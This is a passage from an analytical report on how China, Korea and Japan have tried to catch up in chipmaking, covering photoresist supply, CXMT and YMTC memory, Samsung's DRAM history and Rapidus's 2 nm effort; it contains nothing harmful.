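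Chinese photoresist suppliers show signs of progress. Xuzhou B&C Chemical, whose KrF and ArF resists have passed tests at leading foundries, wants to mass-produce several key resist materials for advanced nodes within five years, or by about 2031. Dinglong, another supplier, reported in a 2026 filing that it had batch orders for eight resists and almost 1,000 gallons of new orders from two large fabs. tphuang reproduced the filing in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, on a defence forum. If each coat uses 2 millilitres and each wafer needs 40 coats, 1,000 gallons would cover about 47,000 wafers, which is less than a month's output for a fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month.

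Resist differs from etching partly for commercial reasons. CSET puts the world market for dry etching tools at $18.5 billion in 2024, several times what chipmakers spend on resist. A fab that switches to a cheaper etcher can save millions of dollars on one machine. Resist is a small part of a wafer's cost, but a bad batch can spoil thousands of wafers, so a fab that changes resist supplier risks losing far more than it could save.

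Engineers can adjust an etcher's gas, pressure and power after installing it, and SMIC's multi-patterning gives them many etching steps to practise on. A resist maker, by contrast, has to get the chemistry right before delivery and repeat it in every batch, with almost no impurities. Oxford Economics expects resist and silicon wafers to be a further bottleneck for China because of these purity requirements.

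Chinese fabs have also had less reason to replace imported resist than imported tools, because the United States cut off many of their tools but Japan still sells them resist. Chinese suppliers' share of below 1% may therefore reflect a lack of customers as well as a lack of ability, and it could rise quickly if Japan stopped exports. Until it rose, the fabs would have to rely on their stocks of resist, which spoils with age.

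### Mask blanks, gases and design software

Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make almost all the blanks for EUV masks, and no Chinese company is known to supply them in volume. No fab in China has an EUV scanner, so a Chinese supplier would also have no domestic fab to sell to.

Specialty gases are probably a smaller obstacle. For example, DUV lasers need neon, which China can extract at its own steelworks. But purifying and mixing gases for the most advanced processes is harder.

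The leading suppliers of chip design software are Synopsys and Cadence in the United States and Siemens of Germany. China has more than 100 developers, according to TrendForce, and Empyrean is the best known. Their main difficulty is supplying every tool needed to design an advanced chip, and a designer who lacks even one has to go back to an American supplier. However, they don't need a factory to develop software, so they can work on it without waiting for a domestic lithography scanner.

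### A domestic 7 nm trial line by 2030

In early 2026, SMIC co-founder Wang Yangyuan and co-authors including the heads of Naura, Empyrean and the memory maker YMTC published an unusually blunt assessment of China's chip industry. In *Building an independent and controllable integrated circuit industry system* (Wang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), they call it "small, fragmented, and weak", in the translation used by Tom's Hardware. More than 180 companies make wafer-fab equipment, for example, and many of them compete to sell the same products.

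Wang and colleagues also complain that toolmakers and fabs have no good way to share the cost of failed trials. They want mergers, more state investment and a shared platform for testing tools. For EUV, they report breakthroughs in the laser, stages and optics, but say combining them into one machine needs national coordination.

By 2030, they aim to have a self-reliant 28 nm production system, stable 14 nm production, and a 7 nm line built entirely from domestic tools in trial operation. heise online's *Lithography systems* concludes that the industry does not expect to catch up by then, since TSMC plans to start making 1.4 nm chips in late 2028. A trial line in 2030 would reach the third finishing line (some working chips) twelve years after TSMC began volume production at 7 nm.

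The executives have an interest in sounding gloomy, because they are asking for money and their companies would probably gain from mergers. But Ye and colleagues describe the same problem, with more than five Chinese companies in almost every category of tool that China can already make. Price competition is also cutting into profits. AMEC's gross margin fell to 39.2% in 2025, and that of ACM Research, which specializes in cleaning tools, fell from 50.1% to 44.4%. Mergers would leave more money for research but give fabs fewer alternatives if their chosen supplier failed.

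Wei Shaojun, another co-author, is more hopeful about the longer term. He thinks China could end its reliance on foreign technology within a decade, Li reports in *China's chip architect says country is entering 'uncharted territory'*.

### Parallel or serial delays

AI Futures Project asks whether China can work on all the missing parts at once or has to finish some before starting others. The answer could change a forecast by many years. Suppose the scanner takes eight years, and resist, mask blanks and inspection take three years each. The total is eight years if all four projects start together, eleven if the other three start together once the scanner is finished, and seventeen if each project waits for the one before it.

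Even if all the tools and materials for a production line are developed in parallel, the line can't run until the slowest one is ready. If a 7 nm line depended on ten of them, each with an independent 90% chance of being ready by 2030, the chance that all ten would be ready is 0.9^10, or about 35%. In practice the chances are not independent, because the projects share state funding and some parts suppliers, which makes them more likely to succeed or fail together.

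For DUV, most of the work can proceed in parallel because Chinese fabs can test each domestic tool or material on lines that already use ASML's scanners. SMIC is testing Naura's etchers at 7 nm this way. The timeline should therefore depend mostly on whichever tool or material takes longest to develop, probably the domestic immersion scanner. If its development follows ASML's schedule, the scanner would not be good enough for 7 nm until about 2033, two years after Xuzhou B&C's target for advanced resist materials.

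New tools could still have to wait for fabs to test them. Tom's Hardware reports that qualifying a new etching or deposition tool on a leading-edge line takes 18 to 24 months. A fab can't replace all its tools at once, because its engineers would not know which new machine had caused a fault. Suppose 100 types of tool still needed a qualified Chinese replacement, each took two years to qualify, and one fab could test 25 at a time. One fab would need eight years to qualify them all, while two fabs that divided the work and shared their results would need four. This is a good argument for the executives' test platform. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) describes the lack of close feedback between toolmakers and fabs as the critical barrier at advanced nodes.

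Developing materials for EUV involves more waiting because suppliers need a working scanner to finish the job. Chemists can test resists on small samples with a laboratory light source, but they cannot tune them for production until a scanner exposes whole wafers at a steady dose. Mask makers also need printed wafers to learn which tiny flaws in a mask blank affect the printed pattern. China could avoid some of this delay by using imported resists and blanks in its first EUV scanners, if Japan allowed it. The first EUV chips could then arrive years before a fully domestic supply chain, but Japan could halt their production by cutting off these materials.

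## Catching up in memory chips: Samsung, CXMT and YMTC

Newcomers have overtaken the leaders in memory chips more than once. Market leadership first passed from the United States to Japan around 1980, then from Japan to South Korea in the 1990s (Shin, 2015, *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*). Intel led in microprocessors throughout. China's two main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, started in 2016 and now sell in volume.

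### Why memory is easier to chase

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) holds the data a computer is working on. Each DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor, with a transistor as its switch. The charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep rewriting it. Flash memory traps charge inside an insulator, where it stays for years without power. Phones and solid-state drives use flash for storage.

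Memory makers all build to the same published standards, and in the 1980s each new DRAM generation held four times as many bits as the last. Kenney (1998), in *Institutions and knowledge*, considers DRAM an excellent target for followers for this reason. A follower could see years ahead what it had to build, and computer makers would buy from anyone because brands hardly mattered. A foundry, by contrast, has to persuade each customer to design a chip for its process, and a customer that switches foundries has to redo much of that work.

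A memory chip also repeats one small cell billions of times. Manufacturers add spare rows and columns of cells that can replace faulty ones after testing, so a memory chip may still work despite a defect that would ruin a processor.

The disadvantage is that buyers choose mainly on price, and prices swing sharply, so an entrant can master the process and still go bankrupt. Samsung made a profit of $3 billion in 1995, 80% of it from DRAM. In 1996, by Kenney's figures, it earned less than $200 million from DRAM.

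### Samsung, from the 64K chip to first place

Samsung developed a 64K DRAM, which stores about 64,000 bits, in 1983, nine years after entering the semiconductor business. According to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*, Samsung built the factory in six months instead of the usual two to three years, and was then four years behind the American and Japanese leaders. Chin Dae-je, a manager in Samsung's memory business, gave slightly different figures in The Moscow Times' *Samsung Unveils New Chip* (1994). The table compares his figures with other accounts.

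| Generation | Lag, according to Chin | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | About 5 years | 4 years |
| 256K | No figure | 2 years |
| 1M | 2 years | 1 to 2 years |
| 4M | 6 months | 6 months to 1 year |
| 16M | No figure | First in mass production, 1991 |
| 64M | Ahead | First to develop it, 1992 |

The accounts differ partly because they date different events. *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009) counts from Samsung's first working 1M chip, in July 1986, and finds a lag of one year. Kenney counts from the end of a joint Korean project in 1988 and finds a lag of two years. ETRI, the state research institute that worked on the 4M chip with Samsung and its Korean rivals, puts that project one year behind Japan and the United States.

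By Chin's figures, Samsung's lag behind the leaders fell from about five years in 1983 to six months by 1988 or 1989, so it covered about ten years of their progress in five or six. It became the largest DRAM maker in 1992, nine years after its first DRAM and eighteen after it entered the chip business. Before Samsung's first 64M samples, Tech Monitor reported that the company made more 1M chips than anyone else but was still third in 4M chips, behind Toshiba and Hitachi.

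Samsung licensed its first designs, for 64K and 256K chips, from Micron, then a small American company, and process technology from Sharp in Japan, according to SEAJ Journal (2014). Japanese competition was driving many American companies out of DRAM, which made them willing to sell what they knew. Kenney cites a count of 53 technology agreements for the Korean chip industry, 48 of them for making wafers. When no foreign company would supply a 1M design, the government organised the joint project.

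Korean companies also opened laboratories in Silicon Valley, where they hired engineers to work there and in Korea. Kenney considers these laboratories their most important source of knowledge. The companies often used other people's inventions first and paid later, when a court or settlement required it. By one estimate, royalties to American companies cost them more than a tenth of the value of their chip production.

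Most of the remaining knowledge came with the machines. Even in 1989, Korea imported 97% of its chipmaking equipment and 90% of its raw materials. The suppliers' engineers, who had already worked in the best American and Japanese fabs, installed the equipment and taught the buyers how to run it. Samsung could concentrate on improving its process because it did not have to develop its own scanners or etchers.

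Samsung then spent heavily, even in bad years. From 1987 to 1992 its semiconductor division invested about 40% of its revenue in plant and equipment, nearly twice the industry average. One risk it took was moving early from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers. Shin gives figures from Samsung that show why this paid off. An 8-inch line normally cost 1.4 times as much per wafer as a 6-inch line but produced 1.8 times as many chips. Because the industry was in a recession, toolmakers offered discounts that lowered the 1.4 to 1.2. Samsung's investment per chip was therefore a third lower than with 6-inch wafers.

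Samsung also developed the 4M and 16M chips almost simultaneously, so that it would not finish one generation just as the leaders moved to the next. Japanese companies had beaten the Americans in the same way with the 16K and 64K chips. Toshiba produced a 16M sample slightly earlier than Samsung, and Toshiba's chip ran much faster. But Samsung took only two years from development to mass production, a year less than the established companies. Its designers and production engineers worked at the same site and developed each chip together, so they found many manufacturing problems early.

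Samsung had some luck too. In 1986 the United States and Japan signed a trade agreement that effectively set a minimum price for DRAM. The price of 256K chips stopped falling for about three years, just when Korean companies needed to recover the cost of their first factories.

Economists disagree about how much the Korean government contributed. Shin gives most of the credit to the companies and quotes a state research institute's confidential report, which said that a chip industry needed a population of over 100 million, more than Korea had. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, stress that the government had named semiconductors a strategic product in the 1970s and paid for most of the country's research on them through the 1980s. Both can be right, since Samsung decided to enter despite officials' doubts, but state research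 mattered once foreign companies stopped selling designs.

### How costs fall with experience

The Korean companies lost money at first because a new producer has low yields. Early in the production of a new memory chip, up to 90% of the chips may be faulty, but this can fall below 10% with experience. Irwin and Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994) measured the effect with quarterly data on 32 companies and seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992. On average, the cost of a chip fell by 20% each time a company's experience doubled.

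Suppose a chip costs $10 to make after the first million, and the cost falls 20% each time cumulative output doubles. It then costs $8 after two million chips and $1.07 after ten doublings, or about a billion chips. At a fixed rate of output, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so a company that wants to keep cutting costs quickly has to keep building factories. This helps explain why Samsung's investment mattered so much.

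A company also learns from its rivals, through suppliers, customers and engineers who change jobs. Irwin and Klenow found that a chip made by another company added about 0.3 times as much to a firm's experience as a chip of its own, whether the other company was in the same country or abroad. With a learning rate of 20%, the relationship is roughly:

experience = own output + 0.3 × everyone else's output

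cost ∝ experience^(−0.32)

Suppose the leader has made 100 million chips, other established companies have made 300 million, and an entrant has made one million. Including what each learns from other companies' production, the leader's experience is equivalent to about 190 million chips and the entrant's to 121 million, so the entrant's costs are only 16% higher. If neither company learned from others, the entrant's costs would be 4.4 times the leader's.

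The spillover is less certain than the learning rate. Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares. Their first method gave very imprecise estimates of the spillover. The figure of 0.3 comes from a second method, which relies on a stronger assumption about costs. They note that this method overstates the spillover if the assumption is wrong.

Goldberg and colleagues have since estimated a similar learning rate, about 22%, from data on chip manufacturers between 2004 and 2019. They also found large spillovers across borders, but warned that companies and governments can limit these by refusing to share technology. They found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. The true figure could be well below 0.3 for a company under sanctions, although such a company can still hire people and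 study its rivals' chips.

Findings also differ on whether experience carries over to the next product. Irwin and Klenow found only weak carryover, in two of seven DRAM generations. That would favour newcomers, because each new generation would be nearly a fresh start. But Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that learning carried over widely in EPROMs, an older kind of memory that keeps data without power. Goldberg and colleagues found that it carried over between processes at the same manufacturer. Samsung's record after 1992 also suggests that experience carries over. Other companies had lost the lead at almost every change of generation, but Samsung kept it for more than two decades. It soon had three generations in development at once and moved to 12-inch wafers before its rivals.

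### CXMT and what Qimonda left behind

When CXMT started in Hefei, China, in 2016, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominated DRAM and owned most of the patents. CXMT got its first technology from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that had gone bankrupt in 2009. According to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), a Canadian company bought about 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications in 2015 for roughly €30 million, and its subsidiary licensed many of them to CXMT in December 2019. CXMT's managers have also said that they obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents.

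The most valuable part of the Qimonda technology that CXMT inherited was the cell design. In every DRAM, a wire called the wordline switches a row of transistors on and off. Qimonda buried this wire in a trench below the surface of the silicon, which cut the area of a cell by a quarter, from 8F² to 6F², where F is the smallest feature a process can print. All three leading DRAM makers now also use a buried wordline, so CXMT had a design that it could keep shrinking.

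CXMT's engineers could not learn everything from the documents. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that some knowledge is specific to the place where a company develops a process, and that the company loses this knowledge when it moves the process to another factory. CXMT hired people to fill the gaps. Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years in DRAM development at Qimonda and its predecessors, became a consultant. Another senior recruit had worked at Micron and Applied Materials. Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT.

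The Hefei government's investment funds supplied 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for CXMT's first phase. In 2023 CXMT's chips cost more than twice as much to make as they sold for. The company made its first annual profit in 2025, when its accumulated losses still stood at 36.65 billion yuan (about $5 billion). Wang and colleagues argue that a private fund with a fixed date for returning its investors' money could not have waited so long for a profit.

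### CXMT's lag at each step

DRAM makers now call successive process generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c instead of naming them by an exact size. Comparing companies by generation is rough because a company's chips can match a generation in density but not in yield, and the leaders started each generation in different years.

| CXMT's step | CXMT | Leaders | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First DDR4 chip, 1x class | 2019 | 1x in 2016, DDR4 in about 2014 | 3 to 5 years |
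| First DDR5 chip, 1z class | About the start of 2025 | 1z in 2019, DDR5 in 2020–21 | 4 to 5 years |
| Fifth-generation process, 1a class | September 2026 | 2021–22 | 4 to 5 years |
| First LPDDR6 chip | August 2026 | Second half of 2026 | None |
| HBM3E | Perhaps 2027 in volume | 2024 | About 3 years |

CXMT began producing chips for DDR4, the computer memory standard the industry adopted in the mid-2010s, three years after the company started. TechInsights' *CXMT NA45B61GX8 D1x 22nm 8Gb DDR4 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* puts an early chip in the 1x class but gives its feature size as 22 nm. Samsung's 1x process was 18 nm, so a three-year lag probably understates how far CXMT was behind.

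CXMT moved to a 16 nm process, its fourth generation, for its first chip built to the newer DDR5 standard. Li reports in *CXMT advances to 16nm DRAM production, pushes 15nm development* that TechInsights found sixteen of these chips in a memory module on sale by early 2025. Each stored 16 gigabits on 67 mm². CXMT then made faster versions. An analyst in Caixin Global's *China's CXMT Takes Aim at Global Leaders With High-End DDR5 Memory Chips* (2025) judged that these met mainstream benchmarks, though he thought the manufacturing process still lagged.

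Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory in one of the Huawei phones they took apart. CXMT had packaged it in November 2025, and its density was consistent with the company's fourth-generation process, which is equivalent to 1z. Another phone in the same series contained Samsung memory that was one generation ahead, at 1a, which Samsung had mass-produced since 2022. By then, the leaders had moved on to 1b and 1c.

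On 20 September 2026 CXMT announced mass production on its fifth-generation process and two new 24-gigabit chips for phones (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). Wang and colleagues equate this generation with 1a. CXMT has kept to the schedule that Li reported early in 2025, which called for a 15 nm process in mass production by late 2026. But the leaders have also advanced, and CXMT's lag in process technology is about as long as it was in 2019.

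The lag in products is much shorter. In August 2026 CXMT announced mass production of LPDDR6, the newest phone memory. SK Hynix planned to start shipping its own in the second half of the year, and Samsung had given no date. However, SK Hynix makes its chip on the 1c process, and TrendForce cites a warning that CXMT has disclosed neither yields nor volumes. A company can meet a new standard with an older process if it accepts a larger chip or higher power consumption. CXMT's LPDDR6 chip therefore shows good design work, but it does not show that the company has caught up in manufacturing.

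The older process also costs more. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT spends over 30% more per bit of DDR5 than its three rivals. They expect CXMT to have about 17% of the world's DRAM capacity in 2027 but ship only 12% of the bits. It has nevertheless become the fourth-largest supplier, with 10% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, according to China Daily's *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026).

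A worldwide DRAM shortage has let CXMT earn high profits despite its cost disadvantage. Its operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, when average prices rose by 57% in three months and the amount of memory it shipped rose by only 11%. Wang (2026), in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*, notes that these profits give the company more to spend on new products. High prices came when CXMT needed money, as they did for Samsung, but they could fall again.

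CXMT can probably go at least one more generation without EUV. Samsung used EUV for its 1a process, but Micron made 1a and 1b without it and adopted it only for the next generation. However, Micron could buy any other tool it wanted, while the United States has restricted China's access to equipment for DRAM at 18 nm and below since October 2022. Wang and colleagues suspect that a lack of equipment and know-how still limits CXMT's yields.

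### High-bandwidth memory

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To make it, a company thins several DRAM dies, stacks them, and connects them with thousands of vertical wires, so that a processor beside the stack can read far more data at once. The United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024, which left Chinese AI chip designers dependent on stockpiles, smuggling and domestic suppliers.

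CXMT was still struggling in June 2026 to make a steady supply of HBM3 in stacks of eight dies. SK Hynix had started volume production of HBM3 in 2022. Wang and colleagues model a yield of about 35% for CXMT's dies and 70% for stacking them, or about 25% overall. If a wafer held 500 dies, 175 would work. That is enough for about 22 stacks, of which about 15 would work. A company with a die yield of 85% and a stacking yield of 90% would get about 48 working stacks from the same wafer.

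Taller stacks are harder to make. If the 30% loss in stacking came equally from each of the eight dies, each would have a 95.6% chance of success, and a stack of twelve would succeed only 59% of the time. In practice the loss would probably be greater, because thin dies warp and crack more easily in taller stacks, and heat has further to travel.

CXMT may skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E, the next version. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun making HBM3E in small quantities, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production. SK Hynix began mass production in 2024, so CXMT would be about three years behind. The 2027 date could easily slip, because CXMT is reportedly still in risk production, when a fab runs wafers before it has finished proving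 the process.

Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet producing HBM in volume in late November 2026. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own brand without naming the manufacturer. If a Chinese company made those stacks, domestic HBM may be further along than CXMT's published results suggest, but the dies could also have come from abroad.

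CXMT has had a commercial reason to move slowly on HBM. Ordinary DRAM gives more than three times as many bits per wafer as CXMT's HBM and earned higher margins during the shortage. Wang and colleagues estimate that only about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month went to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 a year later, partly because the government wants domestic AI chips. At that point the main limit would be yield, since CXMT would have enough wafers.

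### YMTC's bonded wafers

YMTC, in Wuhan, came closer to the leaders in flash than CXMT has in DRAM. Flash makers increase capacity mainly by stacking more layers of cells. They deposit alternating films on the wafer, then etch deep, narrow holes through the stack. Each hole becomes a column of cells. This requires excellent etching and deposition, but the lithography can be fairly coarse, so flash makers do not need EUV.

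A flash chip also needs circuits to select the cells and send data in and out. Other companies usually put these circuits beside or underneath the cells on the same wafer, where the heat used to make the cells can damage the transistors. YMTC makes the circuits on a second wafer, using a process better suited to fast circuits, and bonds the two wafers face to face, much as Huawei bonds the dies in its LogicFolding chips. This method, called Xtacking, requires an extra wafer but saves space on the chip and lets engineers develop both halves at the same time.

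| Layers | YMTC in production | First rival | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2018, in small volumes | Samsung, 2014 | About 4 years |
| 64 | 2019 | Samsung, 2017 | About 2 years |
| 128 | 2021 | SK Hynix, 2019 | About 2 years |
| 232 | Late 2022 | Micron, mid-2022 | Months |

YMTC had nearly caught up within seven years of its founding. Then, in October 2022, the United States restricted exports of equipment for making flash memory with 128 or more layers and barred Americans from helping to make it in China. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from YMTC's fabs, and Apple dropped a plan to buy YMTC's chips. In December, the US government added YMTC to its Entity List, a trade blacklist.

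YMTC survived with more state money. By early 2025 it was selling a chip with about 270 working layers. Samsung had one with 286, and SK Hynix had started producing one with 321. Layer counts are only a rough way to compare the chips, because bonding frees space for more cells on each layer. Korean media reported in 2025 that Samsung had agreed to license YMTC's bonding patents, which suggests that rivals see value in the method. Downing describes 2026 as a record year for both YMTC and CXMT.

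YMTC already had a working process and a large stock of American tools when the restrictions began. It also depended most on etching and deposition, two of the categories in which Chinese toolmakers are strongest. A logic foundry that lost access to scanners would have far fewer alternatives.

### Memory makers that failed

Fujian Jinhua, a third Chinese memory company founded in 2016, lost its suppliers earlier, before it reached volume production. It built a DRAM fab costing more than $5 billion and relied on UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, to develop the process. Micron accused both companies of stealing its designs. In October 2018, the US government put Jinhua on the Entity List. American toolmakers withdrew their staff within days, and UMC stopped work on the project. UMC later pleaded guilty to receiving a stolen trade secret. An American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024, but by then it was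 too late for the company to compete with CXMT.

Other companies failed despite full access to tools. Qimonda owned the buried wordline design, and its German and Chinese engineers were skilled enough to help lay the basis for CXMT's technology, but it ran out of money when DRAM prices collapsed in 2008. Like Toshiba and NEC before it, Qimonda had built its capacitors down into the silicon. Most of the industry stacked them above the surface, which proved easier to shrink, and Qimonda was only beginning to switch.

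Elpida combined the DRAM businesses of NEC, Hitachi and later Mitsubishi, so it started with decades of experience. But it went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it in 2013. Its parent companies had already fallen behind in investment. From 1993 to 2000, Samsung spent 4.7 times as much on DRAM each year as the average of the four main Japanese makers, according to Shin.

Taiwan's DRAM makers bought their tools from the usual suppliers and licensed their processes from foreign partners, much as Samsung had at first. Most never developed a competitive process of their own, so they paid for technology in good years and had little protection when prices fell. ProMOS left the business, Powerchip became a foundry, and Micron acquired Inotera. Nanya survives with a small market share. A lack of skill probably doesn't explain their poor results, since Taiwan had some of the best chip engineers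 in the world and was home to TSMC.

SK Hynix nearly joined this list when it struggled with debt in the early 2000s. Shin credits part of its recovery to a senior engineer who left Samsung in 2001 and brought Samsung's production methods with him. A forecast based only on Samsung and CXMT would therefore overestimate the chance of catching up, even if it were right about how long a successful company needs.

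### What carries over to logic and lithography

Samsung took nine years to go from its first DRAM to first place, and YMTC took about six years from its founding to nearly match its rivals' layer counts. CXMT is still four to five years behind in process technology after ten years. An entrant in logic would probably need at least as long as these companies, because logic chips lack memory's spare cells and common standards, and the entrant would have to win customers who design their chips around its process. SMIC is also about five years behind TSMC, though its next process may trail by eight.

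Today's leaders are also harder to catch than Toshiba and NEC were. Those companies had begun moving money from DRAM into other chips when Samsung challenged them, while TSMC earns most of its revenue from the kind of chips an entrant would want to make.

All the successful memory companies learned to run machines that other companies had already perfected. Their histories can help estimate how long Japan or Europe would need to master a process with ASML's scanners, but not how long they would need to build a scanner. Korea is the clearest example, because its companies have led the world in memory for more than thirty years and still buy their EUV scanners from ASML.

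Japan built up its toolmakers while catching up in DRAM. Shin notes that it cut the imported share of its equipment from 70–80% in 1976 to about 50% in 1980. But Japan already had a strong machinery industry, and its companies could keep importing the machines they couldn't yet make. China also has a large machinery industry, but it has lost access to the machines that are hardest to make and has to replace them. So it can't follow Samsung's approach of mastering the process first and leaving the machines to foreign suppliers.

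## Japan and Europe: entrants that can buy ASML's machines

Japan and Europe can still buy the machines and concentrate on the process, as Samsung did in memory. Japan is trying this at 2 nm with Rapidus, a foundry that eight Japanese companies set up in 2022. Rapidus had an EUV scanner exposing wafers within three years. But in November 2026 it reportedly still could not make the small memory cells that every advanced processor contains. Even TSMC, which already had a finished process and experienced engineers, needed four and a half years to bring a new fab in Arizona to volume production.

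### Rapidus, from the licence to the first transistors

Rapidus's founders include Toyota, Sony and SoftBank. None of them could give it a recent logic process, because Japan's chipmakers had stopped developing their own at around 40 nm. In 2023 DIGITIMES reported that Rapidus was looking for engineers who had developed chips at large Japanese electronics companies between the 1990s and the early 2000s. Those engineers know how a fab works, but they learned on flat transistors, and leading-edge fabs have changed transistor design twice since then.

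In December 2022 Rapidus therefore turned to IBM, which had made a 2 nm chip in its research laboratory in Albany, New York, the year before. The chip uses gate-all-around transistors. In the older design, which SMIC still uses, the gate covers three sides of an upright fin. In a gate-all-around transistor, current flows through a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one, so it can shut off the current more completely. To make the stack, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium and etches away the silicon-germanium. It then fills the gaps, which are only about 10 nm high, with several gate materials.

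Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to Albany in 2023 and 2024, and about 80 of them later returned to set up the process in Hokkaido, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026).

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Partnership with IBM |
| September 2023 | Construction begins |
| December 2024 | ASML delivers the first EUV scanner |
| April 2025 | First EUV exposure |
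| July 2025 | First working 2 nm transistors |
| Early 2026 | First design kit for early customers |
| Summer 2026 | Working memory cells due, reportedly missed |
| October 2027 to March 2028 | Planned start of production, standard chips only |
| April 2028 or later | Planned start of production for AI chips |

Constructing the building and installing the machines caused Rapidus little delay. It took 19 months from the start of construction to the first EUV exposure, and by June 2025 it had connected more than 200 tools, according to a company announcement carried by Design & Reuse. More scanners should not be hard to get. Rapidus wants to process 25,000 wafers a month within a year of starting production. If each wafer needed 20 EUV exposures and each scanner could do 3,000 exposures a day, six scanners would be enough. ASML could build six in about two months at its 2022 rate.

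The process is taking longer. When Rapidus showed its first 2 nm wafers in July 2025, its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not say how many of the chips worked (Bloomberg Government, *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype*, 2025). A year later the company had still not published a yield. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) mentions reports that yields were improving slowly but gives no number.

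### The missing memory cells

Processors keep their most frequently used data in static random-access memory (SRAM), on the same piece of silicon as the logic. An SRAM cell normally has six transistors. Four form a loop that holds a one or a zero, and the other two let the processor read or change it. The cell works only if its transistors are closely matched, and fabs make them as small as the process allows.

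东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that Rapidus had not made usable SRAM by November 2026. Rapidus needed stable SRAM production by that summer to stay on schedule, so it was at least months behind. The sources also said Rapidus was struggling to control dust and particles in its cleanroom.

A company can have working transistors and still be far from working SRAM. An advanced processor contains hundreds of millions of SRAM cells. If a chip had 300 million and 99.99% of them worked, 30,000 would still be faulty, far more than the few that spare rows and columns can replace.

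The lack of SRAM also makes other faults harder to find. Every SRAM cell has an address, so when one fails, engineers know exactly where to cut the chip open and look. Fabs therefore use SRAM test chips to measure their progress on a new process. TSMC announced in spring 2024 that more than 80% of its 2 nm SRAM test chips worked, and it began volume production about a year and a half later. If Rapidus reached the same point in mid-2027 and then took as long as TSMC did, it would begin volume production around the end of 2028.

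Rapidus declined to discuss the technical details. It said it still aimed to start production in the second half of its 2027 financial year, which ends in March 2028. It also said that a panel of outside experts had reported progress in September. The panel and the anonymous sources could both be right, because Rapidus could be making progress and still miss its deadline.

On 3 December 2026 Rapidus confirmed a delay for its most important products. It had planned to offer two design kits, which contain the rules and models customers need to design chips for a particular process, at about the same time. The standard kit, for uses such as cars and robots, is now due in early 2027, and the high-performance kit, for AI data centres, in about 2028. Rapidus blamed its customers' rising demands, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). But 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), which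 relays a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, adds that Rapidus also has trouble with its production technology and with improving its memory cells.

Starting with easier products is normal, and Nikkei notes that TSMC does so too. The new dates for AI chips still look optimistic. A customer that received the final kit in early 2028 would probably need at least a year to design a large chip, and the fab would need several more months to make it. Some customers can start earlier with a draft of the kit, but on this schedule most AI chips from Rapidus would arrive in 2029 or 2030.

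TSMC plans to move on to 1.4 nm production in the second half of 2028. TrendForce reports that Rapidus aims to follow in 2029, which would cut its lag to about a year. To do that, Rapidus would have to develop its second process while still working to improve the yield of its first.

### Money and customers

Japan's government had committed 2.454 trillion yen (about $16 billion) to Rapidus by April 2026, according to The Nation's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production* (2026). Tom's Hardware puts the cost of reaching stable 2 nm production at roughly 5 trillion yen. Private investors have been more cautious. In February 2026, 32 companies invested 167.6 billion yen, more than the government had expected but only about 3% of the estimated cost. The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, said the project "cannot afford to fail" (METI's *Press Conference by Minister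 Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026)), and in October he promised support until Rapidus could fund itself. Rapidus is therefore less likely than Nikon to stop for lack of money.

Rapidus also needs customers. In April 2025, Reuters' *Japan's Rapidus in talks with Apple, Google to mass-produce chips, Nikkei reports* described early talks. By February 2026, Koike was talking to more than 60 companies and had quoted prices to about ten. In July, none had placed a large order. If Rapidus spread 5 trillion yen over five years of output at 25,000 wafers a month, the cost would be about $21,000 a wafer, before wages and materials. With the fab half empty, it would be about $42,000.

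Rapidus hopes to attract customers by delivering chips sooner. Most fabs clean and heat wafers in batches, so a wafer often waits until a batch is full. Rapidus processes every wafer individually, which shortens the wait and gives its engineers separate data on each one. If this cut the time in the fab from three months to two, they could test six rounds of changes a year instead of four. But a machine that handles one wafer at a time usually processes fewer per day, and Rapidus has yet to show that the method helps in volume production.

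### What IBM's licence saved

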